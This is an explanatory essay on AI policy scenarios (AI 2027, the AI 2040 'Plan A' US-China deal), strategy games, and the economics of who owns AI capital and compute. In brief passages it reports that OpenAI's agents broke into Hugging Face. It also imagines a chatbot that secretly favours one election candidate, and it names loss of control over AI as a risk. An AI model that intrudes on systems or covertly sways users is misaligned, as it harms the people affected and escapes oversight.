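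A writer also settles a lot by choosing who makes the decision at the branch point. Congress, the courts and the voters have no part in the committee's vote. The authors had good reason to give the committee that choice if they expected AI companies to become powerful enough to decide without them. But readers can't learn from the story what elections or ownership laws could change, because the decisive vote takes place in private after those things have stopped mattering. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the slowdown ending a "hail mary pass" that the authors let succeed to show that success was possible in theory.

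### Starting from the wanted end

In a normative scenario, the analyst starts from a desired outcome, such as a country using half as much energy, and works backwards to find what would have to happen and when. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed the term "backcasting" for this in 1982. If the steps would take longer than the time available, the goal is out of reach, or at least work on it has to start sooner.

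People want different futures. In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, published two positive pathways to 2035 in its *AI Pathways* project. In one, societies build powerful AI tools for particular purposes and hold back from building autonomous general systems. In the other, many independent groups develop decentralised and defensive technologies, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, so that no single group needs to be in charge. A government that followed the first pathway would need strong rules about what companies may build, and supporters of the second would distrust a government with that much authority.

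*AI 2040*, the longest normative scenario about AI, was published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's own team, the AI Futures Project. The announcement describes its subject, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Thomas Larsen, who led the work, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Plan A runs forwards from the present, but the team worked from a list of outcomes it wanted to avoid. In order of importance, these are losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, mass job loss, and terrorism with AI-designed weapons. The story assumes that the American government is wise and does what the team recommends, but other countries have to behave believably, and they try to cheat when they would gain from it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's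 *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The choice comes in the American presidential election of 2028, when the candidates argue over five plans. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare in order of speed:

- Plan D is to race as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B is to slow China down as well, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes.
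- Plan A is a deal with China to continue slowly and under inspection.
- Plan S is to shut down AI development altogether.

The new president chooses Plan A in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. According to Alexander, the team estimates that the countries would find 98.5% of the existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. This estimate sets a limit on how long the two countries can safely wait.

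Research then becomes public. Companies may train new models only in data centres where inspectors from several countries record what happens. They publish their methods but not the trained weights, and conversations between customers and AI systems stay private. Kokotajlo argues that publication would spread power by letting companies in other countries catch up and by letting courts, legislatures and the public see what goals a company had given its AI. A chatbot with 100 million users that secretly favoured one candidate could affect an election, and outsiders currently have no good way to check for this.

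In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI that is as good as the best human experts in every field, and much cheaper. Before the pause, output is already rising by about 85% a year in 2032–33. Governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, so that neither side can outgrow and then overpower the other. They enforce the cap by limiting total computing power and auctioning permits to use it. The revenue pays for a citizen's dividend, which is badly needed because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the dividend also protects the deal. If the public suffered the disruption and a few firms took the gains, voters would have little reason to keep the deal.

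Control is spread more widely in Plan A than in either ending of *AI 2027*. Several companies in several countries have equivalent systems, and Americans still vote. But the United States and China make the main decisions, and Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. In 2040, once the researchers are confident that AI systems are fully aligned, governments give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. Whether people would still be in charge after that depends on whether the researchers were right.

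### Why would the government stop at a deal?

The most telling objection to Plan A came from an admiring reader, who asked in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. By 2028 in the team's story, voters are frightened and candidates are competing to offer the most dramatic solution. Taking over unpopular companies is easier to explain than a system of inspections with China. The Defense Production Act already gives the president emergency powers over industry. A president who believed that superintelligence was coming and could kill everyone would be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

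Government ownership of AI companies was already under public debate in 2026. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to run the two companies for the public good if investors lose faith in them. R Street's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence* opposes such ideas, but it reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of every large AI company. According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he has thought about nationalisation and that it doesn't seem "super likely" on the current path.

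Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has made a related criticism. He thinks Plan A would give the state the tools for repression, and that it makes no sense to address concentrated power by giving that power to somebody else. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Kokotajlo's team says that companies stay private under the plan, and that the president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block its products. The team also says that publishing the research would make it easier for the public to see when a president was bullying one company and sparing another. A reader of the response objected that using those powers today would lose a president a lot of political support, and that the courts might stop it.

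The reply partly answers Krier, but it strengthens the other objection. If a president can already seize an AI company without much trouble, the authors need to explain why this one doesn't. The plan's design provides a better answer. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all. If companies in China, India and Europe had equally good systems, an American president who took over the American companies would not control all the world's advanced AI, which would limit the damage abroad. Americans would still have to rely on their own courts and elections, though they would have more information about what the government's AI was doing.

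*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the United States and China can destroy each other's new data centres but have no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, so whichever has more bargaining power would decide. One of the plan's authors replied in the essay's discussion that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. They added that even a loose arrangement with open research would be a significant improvement on having none.

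Mowshowitz reports a more general complaint from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan. Ngo thinks the story mixes what the authors expect with what they hope for, so readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The response to Krier concedes that the team would have liked to do better here, and says the problem comes with the format. An assumptions page on the plan's website is meant to help. Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in American law before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is more realistic and would make a deal easier to get.

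Writing the plan as a story with dates made conflicts within it easier to find. While drafting, the team often had an idea that looked good until it contradicted another part of the plan, and they had to choose between the two. An ordinary policy paper can list ten recommendations without showing that they work together. The story format also helps critics find conflicts, as the questions about takeover and dispute settlement show. But it can only test what happens after the government has agreed to act, and most people doubt that the government would agree.

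### Letting people play the choices out

A role-playing game lets players, rather than the scenario's writer, decide what each government does. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox developed *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and leading AI companies. In each round they choose what to research, what to spend and whom to deal with. They can make public agreements and act in secret. Facilitators then work out the consequences, and the next round begins with more advanced technology.

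Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between players kept making the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Companies and governments wanted different things, even when they were on the same side. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is little use if a rival can steal the model. Sudden crises changed the course of many games. Nearly all the games that went well did so because players coordinated despite strong reasons to compete.

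The patterns in these games are useful because nobody scripted them. A player who has promised to slow down and then suspects a rival of cheating feels pressure to break the promise, which an author who controls both sides can easily underestimate. The games are weaker as evidence about the real world. Their designers decided which technologies exist and how dangerous they are, so a game in which racing leads to disaster partly reflects the designers' beliefs. The findings come from facilitators' experience, not a controlled comparison. Players also risk nothing when they sign a treaty, while a real president would need the Senate's approval.

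Kokotajlo would like American officials to test AI plans this way, and his own team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. His example is a Japanese navy rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. As he tells it, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the real Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the battle went much like the game. The story supports war games, but it also shows that planners can ignore an accurate result.

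### Should planners put probabilities on their own decisions?

The AI Futures Project gives a probability of 5 to 20% that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, and revises the estimate in response to events. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said the team had raised the probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut that of Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

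Climate researchers have argued for years about whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. In 2001 Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that the leading scenarios came without probabilities, so policymakers couldn't tell how seriously to take the worst ones. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate probabilities for physical events that repeat, but not for future social choices. Part of the difficulty is that people can read a forecast of their own behaviour and then act differently.

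Whether a probability is useful depends on who is using it. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for devices that verify what happens in a data centre, and the devices are useful only if there is a deal. The foundation can't decide whether there will be a deal, so it needs the odds. The devices are worth four times as much to it if the chance of a deal is 20% as they are if the chance is 5%.

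If analysts give Plan A a low probability because they expect the president to reject it, that probability gives the president no reason to reject it. Some decision theorists, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options at all while deliberating. Others disagree, but either way the president should compare the chances of a good or bad result under each plan. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, but he thinks the risk is much higher under Plan D. By his estimates, then, the 15% risk isn't a reason to choose Plan D over Plan A.

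The president does need probabilities for what other people will do, including future presidents. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036 to last until 2040. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, although the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a similar problem in 1986. In their example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should decline, even though he could accept and do the work. Others reply that he shouldn't get out of an obligation by predicting his own laziness.

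The case for Jackson and Pargetter's answer is stronger for a government, because the president who signs the deal isn't the one who would break it. A broken deal could be worse than none, because the world might have a hundred times more computing power by then. The team guesses that this would make AI research about ten times faster, so the race would resume at a much more dangerous speed. Plan A therefore requires every data centre built under the deal to have a kill switch that either country can use. As a cruder safeguard, the Americans would build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese would build theirs in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If a later president or Chinese leader abandoned the deal, both countries would lose the new machines and be left with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

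## If AI does most of the work, who receives the income?

Neither the British officials nor the Centre for Future Generations wrote a scenario in which ordinary citizens own much of the AI industry, although Brain thought ownership decided the outcome. In rich countries, the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies have usually received between 20 and 40% of national income, and workers have received the rest. Most people therefore live on what they earn from work, so owning very little matters less to them.

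AI could change that by moving income from workers to owners. How much would move depends largely on how easily machines can replace people.

### Shares and wages can move in opposite directions

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5.

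The standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution is:

Y = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of productivity, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a worker or a machine earns what one more of them would add to output. It follows that:

capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

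As capital per worker rises, the capital share rises if σ is above 1 (r is positive) and falls if σ is below 1 (r is negative). If σ is exactly 1, the output formula takes a different form and the capital share stays at a.

In this example, the capital share starts at 35%, and capital per worker rises a hundredfold while the technology stays the same. If K and L both start at 1, then a is 0.35. With σ at 1.5, r is one third, and the cube root of 100 is about 4.64, so the new capital share is 0.35 × 4.64 divided by (0.35 × 4.64 + 0.65), or about 71%. The table gives results for three elasticities, with everything except the share shown as a multiple of its starting level.

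| σ | Capital share | Output | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 35% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 11.8 | 5.2 | 24 |

Workers receive 93% of income in the first row and only 29% in the last, but their wages are higher in the last because output has grown so much. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls, but workers still fall behind the owners, whose income rises 24-fold while wages rise about fivefold.

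The example is favorable to workers because it only adds machines. In this function, adding machines always makes a worker more valuable, unless the two are perfect substitutes. Wages can fall only if the technology itself changes so that machines can do work that used to need a person.

### When machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that change. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task a human can. The model divides work into very small tasks ranked by complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises each year as computing improves. Production needs the whole range of tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

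Automation affects wages in two ways. Plentiful machines take over tasks from scarce workers, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the displaced workers compete for those remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Wages rise at first, then fall as the second effect outweighs the first.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and σ is 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, so people would have every reason to like automation until shortly before wages collapse. Total wages fall by about 85% as the share of tasks machines can do rises from about 83% to ten elevenths, or about 91%, when wages reach their lowest point.

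At its lowest point, a worker's wage equals what a machine of the same ability earns. Output is then A(K + L), where K is machines and L is labor, and the wage is A. In the model, people would earn the same wage if they had no machines at all.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and output grows by around 2% a year with wages roughly keeping up. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years, and in the aggressive one within five. The economy ends up growing by 18% a year, but wages collapse before the last task is automated, after only about three years in the aggressive scenario. With the paper's starting values, wages end at a little over a third of their original level. In the fourth scenario, many tasks are automated quickly,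 but the remaining difficult ones are automated slowly. Wages collapse there too, but by about the ninth year firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again, and wages recover.

These results depend on what else changes. If AI also speeds up research, productivity (A) rises and wages rise with it, even after full automation. Labour may also stay scarce if people insist on humans in enough jobs, such as priests and judges. A fixed resource such as minerals makes the outcome worse for workers. When it accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and fall to the machine's level after 25 years.

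The worry is old. David Ricardo first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution, then decided that they could harm workers. Paul Krugman explains that Ricardo had realised technology can lower wages while raising output. Economists still disagree about whether that happened in Ricardo's time.

Korinek and Suh's basic model has one household, which does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household is better off because it gains far more from its machines than it loses in pay. The same would be true of a country whose citizens all owned equal amounts of capital. A wage collapse is a disaster only for people who own little, which is roughly Brain's point in *Manna*.

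### Would nearly everything go to the owners?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), is the best-known account of what unequal ownership would lead to. It begins with the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They compare capital to water in a desert. The owners of a few oases can charge a lot, but if they all dig more until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops. The first row of the table shows this case, with owners who have a hundred times as many machines and less than half the income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low elasticity, at least for the United States.

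Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI and robots can do all the work. Adding machines will then no longer require adding workers, so capital's share of income will rise towards 100%, and whoever saves the most will own an ever larger part of the world. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives everything, could settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with underused workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

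The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but doubts it will reach 100%. People stop adding capital when the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for saving instead of spending. Faster AI progress makes hardware obsolete sooner. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3% on top, capital must earn more than 33% a year for people to keep adding it, however much already exists. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60 or 70%.

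Depreciation could stop capital from accumulating, but whether it would depends on how much capital earns in a fully automated economy, which nobody knows. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, capital earns 50% a year before depreciation of 10%. Raising depreciation to 30% would cut long-run growth from 18% to 8% a year. If capital earned only 30% at that higher depreciation rate, it would stop accumulating, as Albrecht says.

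Albrecht also regards perfect substitution between people and machines as an extreme case, because it requires an infinite elasticity between the two. Korinek and Suh get perfect substitution with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, by letting machines do every task. So who receives the income depends a good deal on whether some work will always need a person, perhaps because customers want one.

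Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks a lot of work could be worth more to buyers because a person does it. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, he described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value and the AI print lost none, which suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Imas expects the same to apply to parts of ordinary jobs, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis. But he says economists have hardly any data on how much extra people would pay for human involvement across the economy.

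Trammell, in the same interview, called the effect of full automation on the capital share "ambiguous". If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend most of their money on one another's services, and the labour share could even rise. He still expects the labour share to fall, because people keep inventing new goods. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible part of total spending.

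Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, objects to a different assumption, that property law would stay the same even if AI dominated everything. He finds that combination contradictory, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. His objection applies both to Trammell and Patel and to anyone who hopes to protect people by giving them shares, because shares are worth something only while courts enforce ownership.

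### Who owns the capital now?

Trammell and Patel report that in 2023, the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the public company shares held by American households. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022.

Total wealth is spread a little more evenly, mainly because many people own homes. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. But a cheap house is a poor investment in an automated economy, because it doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity.

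The newest AI companies have been even harder for ordinary people to own. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. At the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel noted that an American retirement account couldn't invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and staff and other investors held the rest, so anyone with Microsoft shares indirectly owned a small piece of OpenAI. The foundation's stake is meant to serve the public, but the public doesn't choose the foundation's board.

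The labour share is hard to measure. Trammell and Patel cite a capital share as high as 44% in American business outside farming, which is unusually high by historical standards and leaves 56% for labour. Imas told Patel that much of the apparent decline in the labour share could come from changes in accounting, and that one study that kept the method constant found no decline. Even if the decline is real, it is small compared with the shifts in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

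### What would a public stake pay?

A public wealth fund holds assets for all citizens and may pay them a dividend. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in April 2026. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, the fund would invest in AI developers and other businesses, and citizens would share the returns. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the same document suggested taxes on automated labour and that Sam Altman described it as a starting point. In a June update to *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 400 responses. The idea also suits OpenAI, because a public that owns part of the industry may be less keen to tax it heavily or take it over.

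Suppose the public owns 10% of all American capital through such a fund. With today's output of about $30 trillion a year, and 40% of it going to owners of capital, the fund would receive $1.2 trillion, or about $3,500 for each of 340 million people. If output tripled to $90 trillion and the owners' share rose to 70%, the fund would receive $6.3 trillion, or about $18,500 per person.

The larger figure is an overestimate, because some capital income has to pay for replacing worn-out machines. If replacement takes a third of that income, the payment drops to about $12,400. A fund that pays out everything it earns will also own a shrinking share of the economy while other owners reinvest.

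A fund that paid $18,500 per person would give a family of four $74,000 without any of them working. But if Americans owned the other 90% of capital as unequally as they now own shares, the richest 1% would receive an average of about $9 million each. The family could live well and still have almost no economic influence, so the fund would provide abundance without doing much to spread control.

The sum also leaves out how the public gets its 10%. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a government which borrows to buy shares is making a leveraged bet on business profits. If investors already expect AI to be enormously profitable, share prices will reflect that, and the fund will do very well only if AI beats those expectations. A tax that companies pay in shares would transfer wealth immediately. One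 proposal would apply such a tax once, to companies that make generative AI, which would require deciding which companies those are.

Governments could instead put shares into an account for each person. People who were free to sell their shares might make bad decisions or spend all the money, and in a world without jobs they could never earn it back. If they couldn't sell, the account would hardly differ from a claim on a government fund. Imas also raised the problem of choosing the right companies, since today's leading AI developer could fail and an obscure robotics firm could take its place. A broad index would reduce that risk but would miss companies that are still private.

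### A promise made before the money arrives

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company that adopted it would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Signing costs little, because hardly any company expects to earn that much.

In one illustrative schedule, a company donates none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any profits above 10%. If world output is $110 trillion and a company makes a profit of 2% of that, or $2.2 trillion, it would owe about $230 billion a year, which is only about $28 for each person on Earth. Profits would have to be much larger, or the group of recipients narrower, for these donations to replace anyone's wages.

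A company may also regret the promise once it has the money. OpenAI made a similar one in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the foundation ordinary shares. Those shares may end up worth more or less than the old promise, but the restructuring shows that a company and its investors can renegotiate such terms. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to change, though a company with profits on that scale could afford a long legal fight.

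### Alaska's experience

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a public fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Each year's payment is the same for every recipient, and in 2025 it was $1,000. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with that in a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. That is reassuring about small payments, but it can't show how much people would work if they received $18,500 a year. If machines are doing most of the work anyway, governments may not mind if people work less.

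Alaska's politics may be more informative. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which the legislature has to approve every year. The fund now holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The 2025 dividend was less than 1% of that. Much of the money the state draws from the fund goes to public services instead. Residents benefit from those services and pay no state income tax, but the fund's size doesn't entitle them to a larger dividend.

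### Could taxes and transfers do the same thing?

A government could raise the $6.3 trillion in the example without owning any shares, by collecting an extra 10% of all capital income in tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that any tax on profits already gives the government an implicit stake in business. If the tax covered the same income and everyone received an equal payment, citizens would have the same money as under public ownership. In principle, the government in the American half of *Manna* could have given its people the Australian standard of living while letting the owners keep their robots.

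Taxes and transfers can offset much of the income inequality that comes from unequal ownership. By some measures, wealth is about as unequal in Sweden as in the United States, but incomes after taxes and transfers are much more equal in Sweden. However, Sweden raises most of its revenue from wages and consumption. A country that lost most of its wage income would need to collect far more from consumption or capital.

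The US government would collect much less tax on the income from AI if it all arrived as capital income than if some of it arrived as wages. Dynan and colleagues examine a scenario in which AI makes output 35% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of that income in tax, compared with about 26% if the same people received it as a mixture of wages and capital income. After 30 years, AI would have lowered federal debt by 49% of GDP in the first case and 94% in the second.

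A universal basic income, which pays everyone a fixed sum without conditions, would be expensive at first. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of $15,000 per person at more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. This cost is about a sixth of today's output but would be less than 6% of a $90 trillion economy. An AI boom could make the payment affordable if the government could tax the gains.

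Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying a capital tax. Savers want a certain return after tax, so they would respond to the tax by saving less until the pre-tax return had risen enough to compensate. Firms would then have fewer machines per worker, and wages would fall. This is a strong argument for the years when workers still depend on having machines to work with. Even then, whether workers gained overall would depend on how much of the revenue came back to them. The argument weakens as automation nears completion. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the wage doesn't depend on the number of machines, so a smaller capital stock would slow growth without cutting pay.

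Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If all new investment goes to the other country and capital earns 5% a year, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this happens within a year. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of income today, so taxes on them couldn't raise much more than that. A tax on consumption, with the money shared out equally, would discourage saving less than a tax on capital would. But in a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that it would still let ownership become more and more concentrated.

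Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why explicit public ownership might work better than a tax. First, a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling a public stake would be harder politically and legally. Second, people may see a dividend as their own income, while they see a benefit as somebody else's money. Third, companies try to reduce their taxable profits but have an incentive to increase what they pay shareholders. Alaska's experience supports only part of the first reason, because its fund survived the fall in oil prices but its dividend was reduced. Imas prefers shares to a basic income because he worries that people would depend on whoever is in office for their basic needs, and a fund whose dividend needs a vote every year has the same weakness.

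The case for ownership is strongest where a government can't tax the profits. Kenya can't tax most of the profits of a company in California, but its pension funds can buy the company's shares, much as Norway's oil fund owns shares in companies around the world. For countries without an AI industry, buying shares early may be more realistic than waiting for the United States to share its tax revenue. But the countries that most need the income have the least money to invest.

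Brain was therefore right that ownership matters, but ownership alone doesn't settle the outcome. It determines who receives the income first, and the government can then redistribute that income if it has the power and the will. Shares also carry votes, which a tax can't easily give the public. Even a public stake might do little to change who controls the companies, because a fund designed as a passive investor, to keep politicians from meddling, would leave the decisions to whoever already runs them.

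## How few people could end up controlling advanced AI?

If a public wealth fund leaves the decisions to whoever already runs the AI companies, the number of companies matters. A government can drop a supplier of advanced AI that behaves badly if it has thirty, but if it has only two, it has to tolerate much of their bad behavior. Even with many companies, a few people could hold control, because several companies may obey one government, and a whole government may obey one person.

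### Who makes the money in four AI markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Maximilian Gahntz (2026) uses a two-by-two matrix to define and name four possible AI markets. The axes are commoditisation, or how interchangeable AI models become to buyers, and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive model. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla and writes mainly for European policymakers.

In Generic AI, models are interchangeable and cheap to build. Gahntz compares them to medicines whose patents have expired. The money goes to companies that build applications on the models and to those that already have a way to reach customers, so Europe's lack of leading laboratories is no longer a weakness.

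Brent Crude AI is named after the oil price benchmark. Models are interchangeable here too, but only companies as large as Exxon can afford to produce them. Most of the value goes to infrastructure owners. Application developers also have an opportunity, since they can switch to the cheapest supplier.

In the Specialised Frontiers scenario, capital is not much of a barrier and general-purpose models are similar, but the best model for each industry comes from a company with private data and close ties to it. A German machine-tool maker, for example, might have decades of factory records that no laboratory in California can buy. Such specialists can keep their advantage, and Gahntz considers this scenario Europe's strongest.

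In the Big AI scenario, each generation of models needs more computing power, private data and money than the last, and only the largest companies keep up. They earn oligopoly profits and can squeeze application developers by entering their markets. Gahntz points out that only this scenario justifies what investors are paying for the leading laboratories. If the investors are wrong, control of AI models may spread without much government action.

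Chip makers and providers of computing power do well in all four markets. Even in Generic AI, where many companies can build a model, those companies all depend on a few hardware suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to do so. Although customers in Generic AI can easily switch models, a country that loses access to the chips can't easily replace them.

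Earning the most money also doesn't guarantee control. Oil companies have made enormous profits in countries whose governments could tax or expel them. Gahntz's matrix identifies who would have the resources to seek political power, but a company that captures most of the value in Brent Crude AI could still face a government strong enough to regulate it.

### What does it cost to compete?

Recent spending looks like Big AI. Mother Jones' *Number go up* (2026) reports that eight American technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that the part spent on AI would have paid for eleven Manhattan Projects.

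These sums greatly overstate the cost of building one competitive model. They include spending on things like Amazon's warehouses, and much of the AI hardware is used to serve customers rather than train new systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour.

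Both numbers can be right, because following the leaders costs much less than leading. A follower knows which methods work and can wait for hardware to get cheaper. So the market could look like Big AI at the frontier and like Generic AI a few months behind it. Whether that counts as concentrated depends on how much the newest model can do that the previous one can't.

Few governments could afford to join the leading AI developers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares American private investment in AI, which exceeded $109 billion in 2024, with the roughly $3.3 billion the US government put into AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2025. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

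Ownership of compute is more concentrated than income. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, which left about 10% for all other countries. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* puts American AI compute at 25 gigawatts of power use and says Europe has only a fraction of that and one company near the frontier, Mistral.

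The country shares are rough estimates. They match those in a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Counting secret or unreported clusters could change the Chinese share in particular. The study found that companies owned about 80% of the performance it counted, up from 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. A country can therefore host most of the world's compute while its government owns very little of it.

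### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that a few companies will keep advanced AI to themselves. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back. The British government's 2026 scenarios put open-weight models about three months behind closed ones.

In an interview with Alex Kliment, *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Chinese models are four to eight months behind the American frontier. Her figure is not a measurement, and it covers closed Chinese models as well as open ones. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it offers a rough check on the British figure. West added that the Chinese models are cheaper and about as good for most tasks. Some customers also prefer them because the US government could restrict exports of the most powerful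 American models.

The importance of a lag in months depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the capability of the best systems, on some measure, doubles every four months. A follower four to eight months behind then has a half to a quarter of the leader's capability. If automated AI research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave the follower with 1/16 to 1/256. The Centre for Future Generations treated a one-year lead as its test for a dominant developer, but depending on the speed of progress, a follower a year behind might have a slightly worse chatbot or be at a hopeless military disadvantage.

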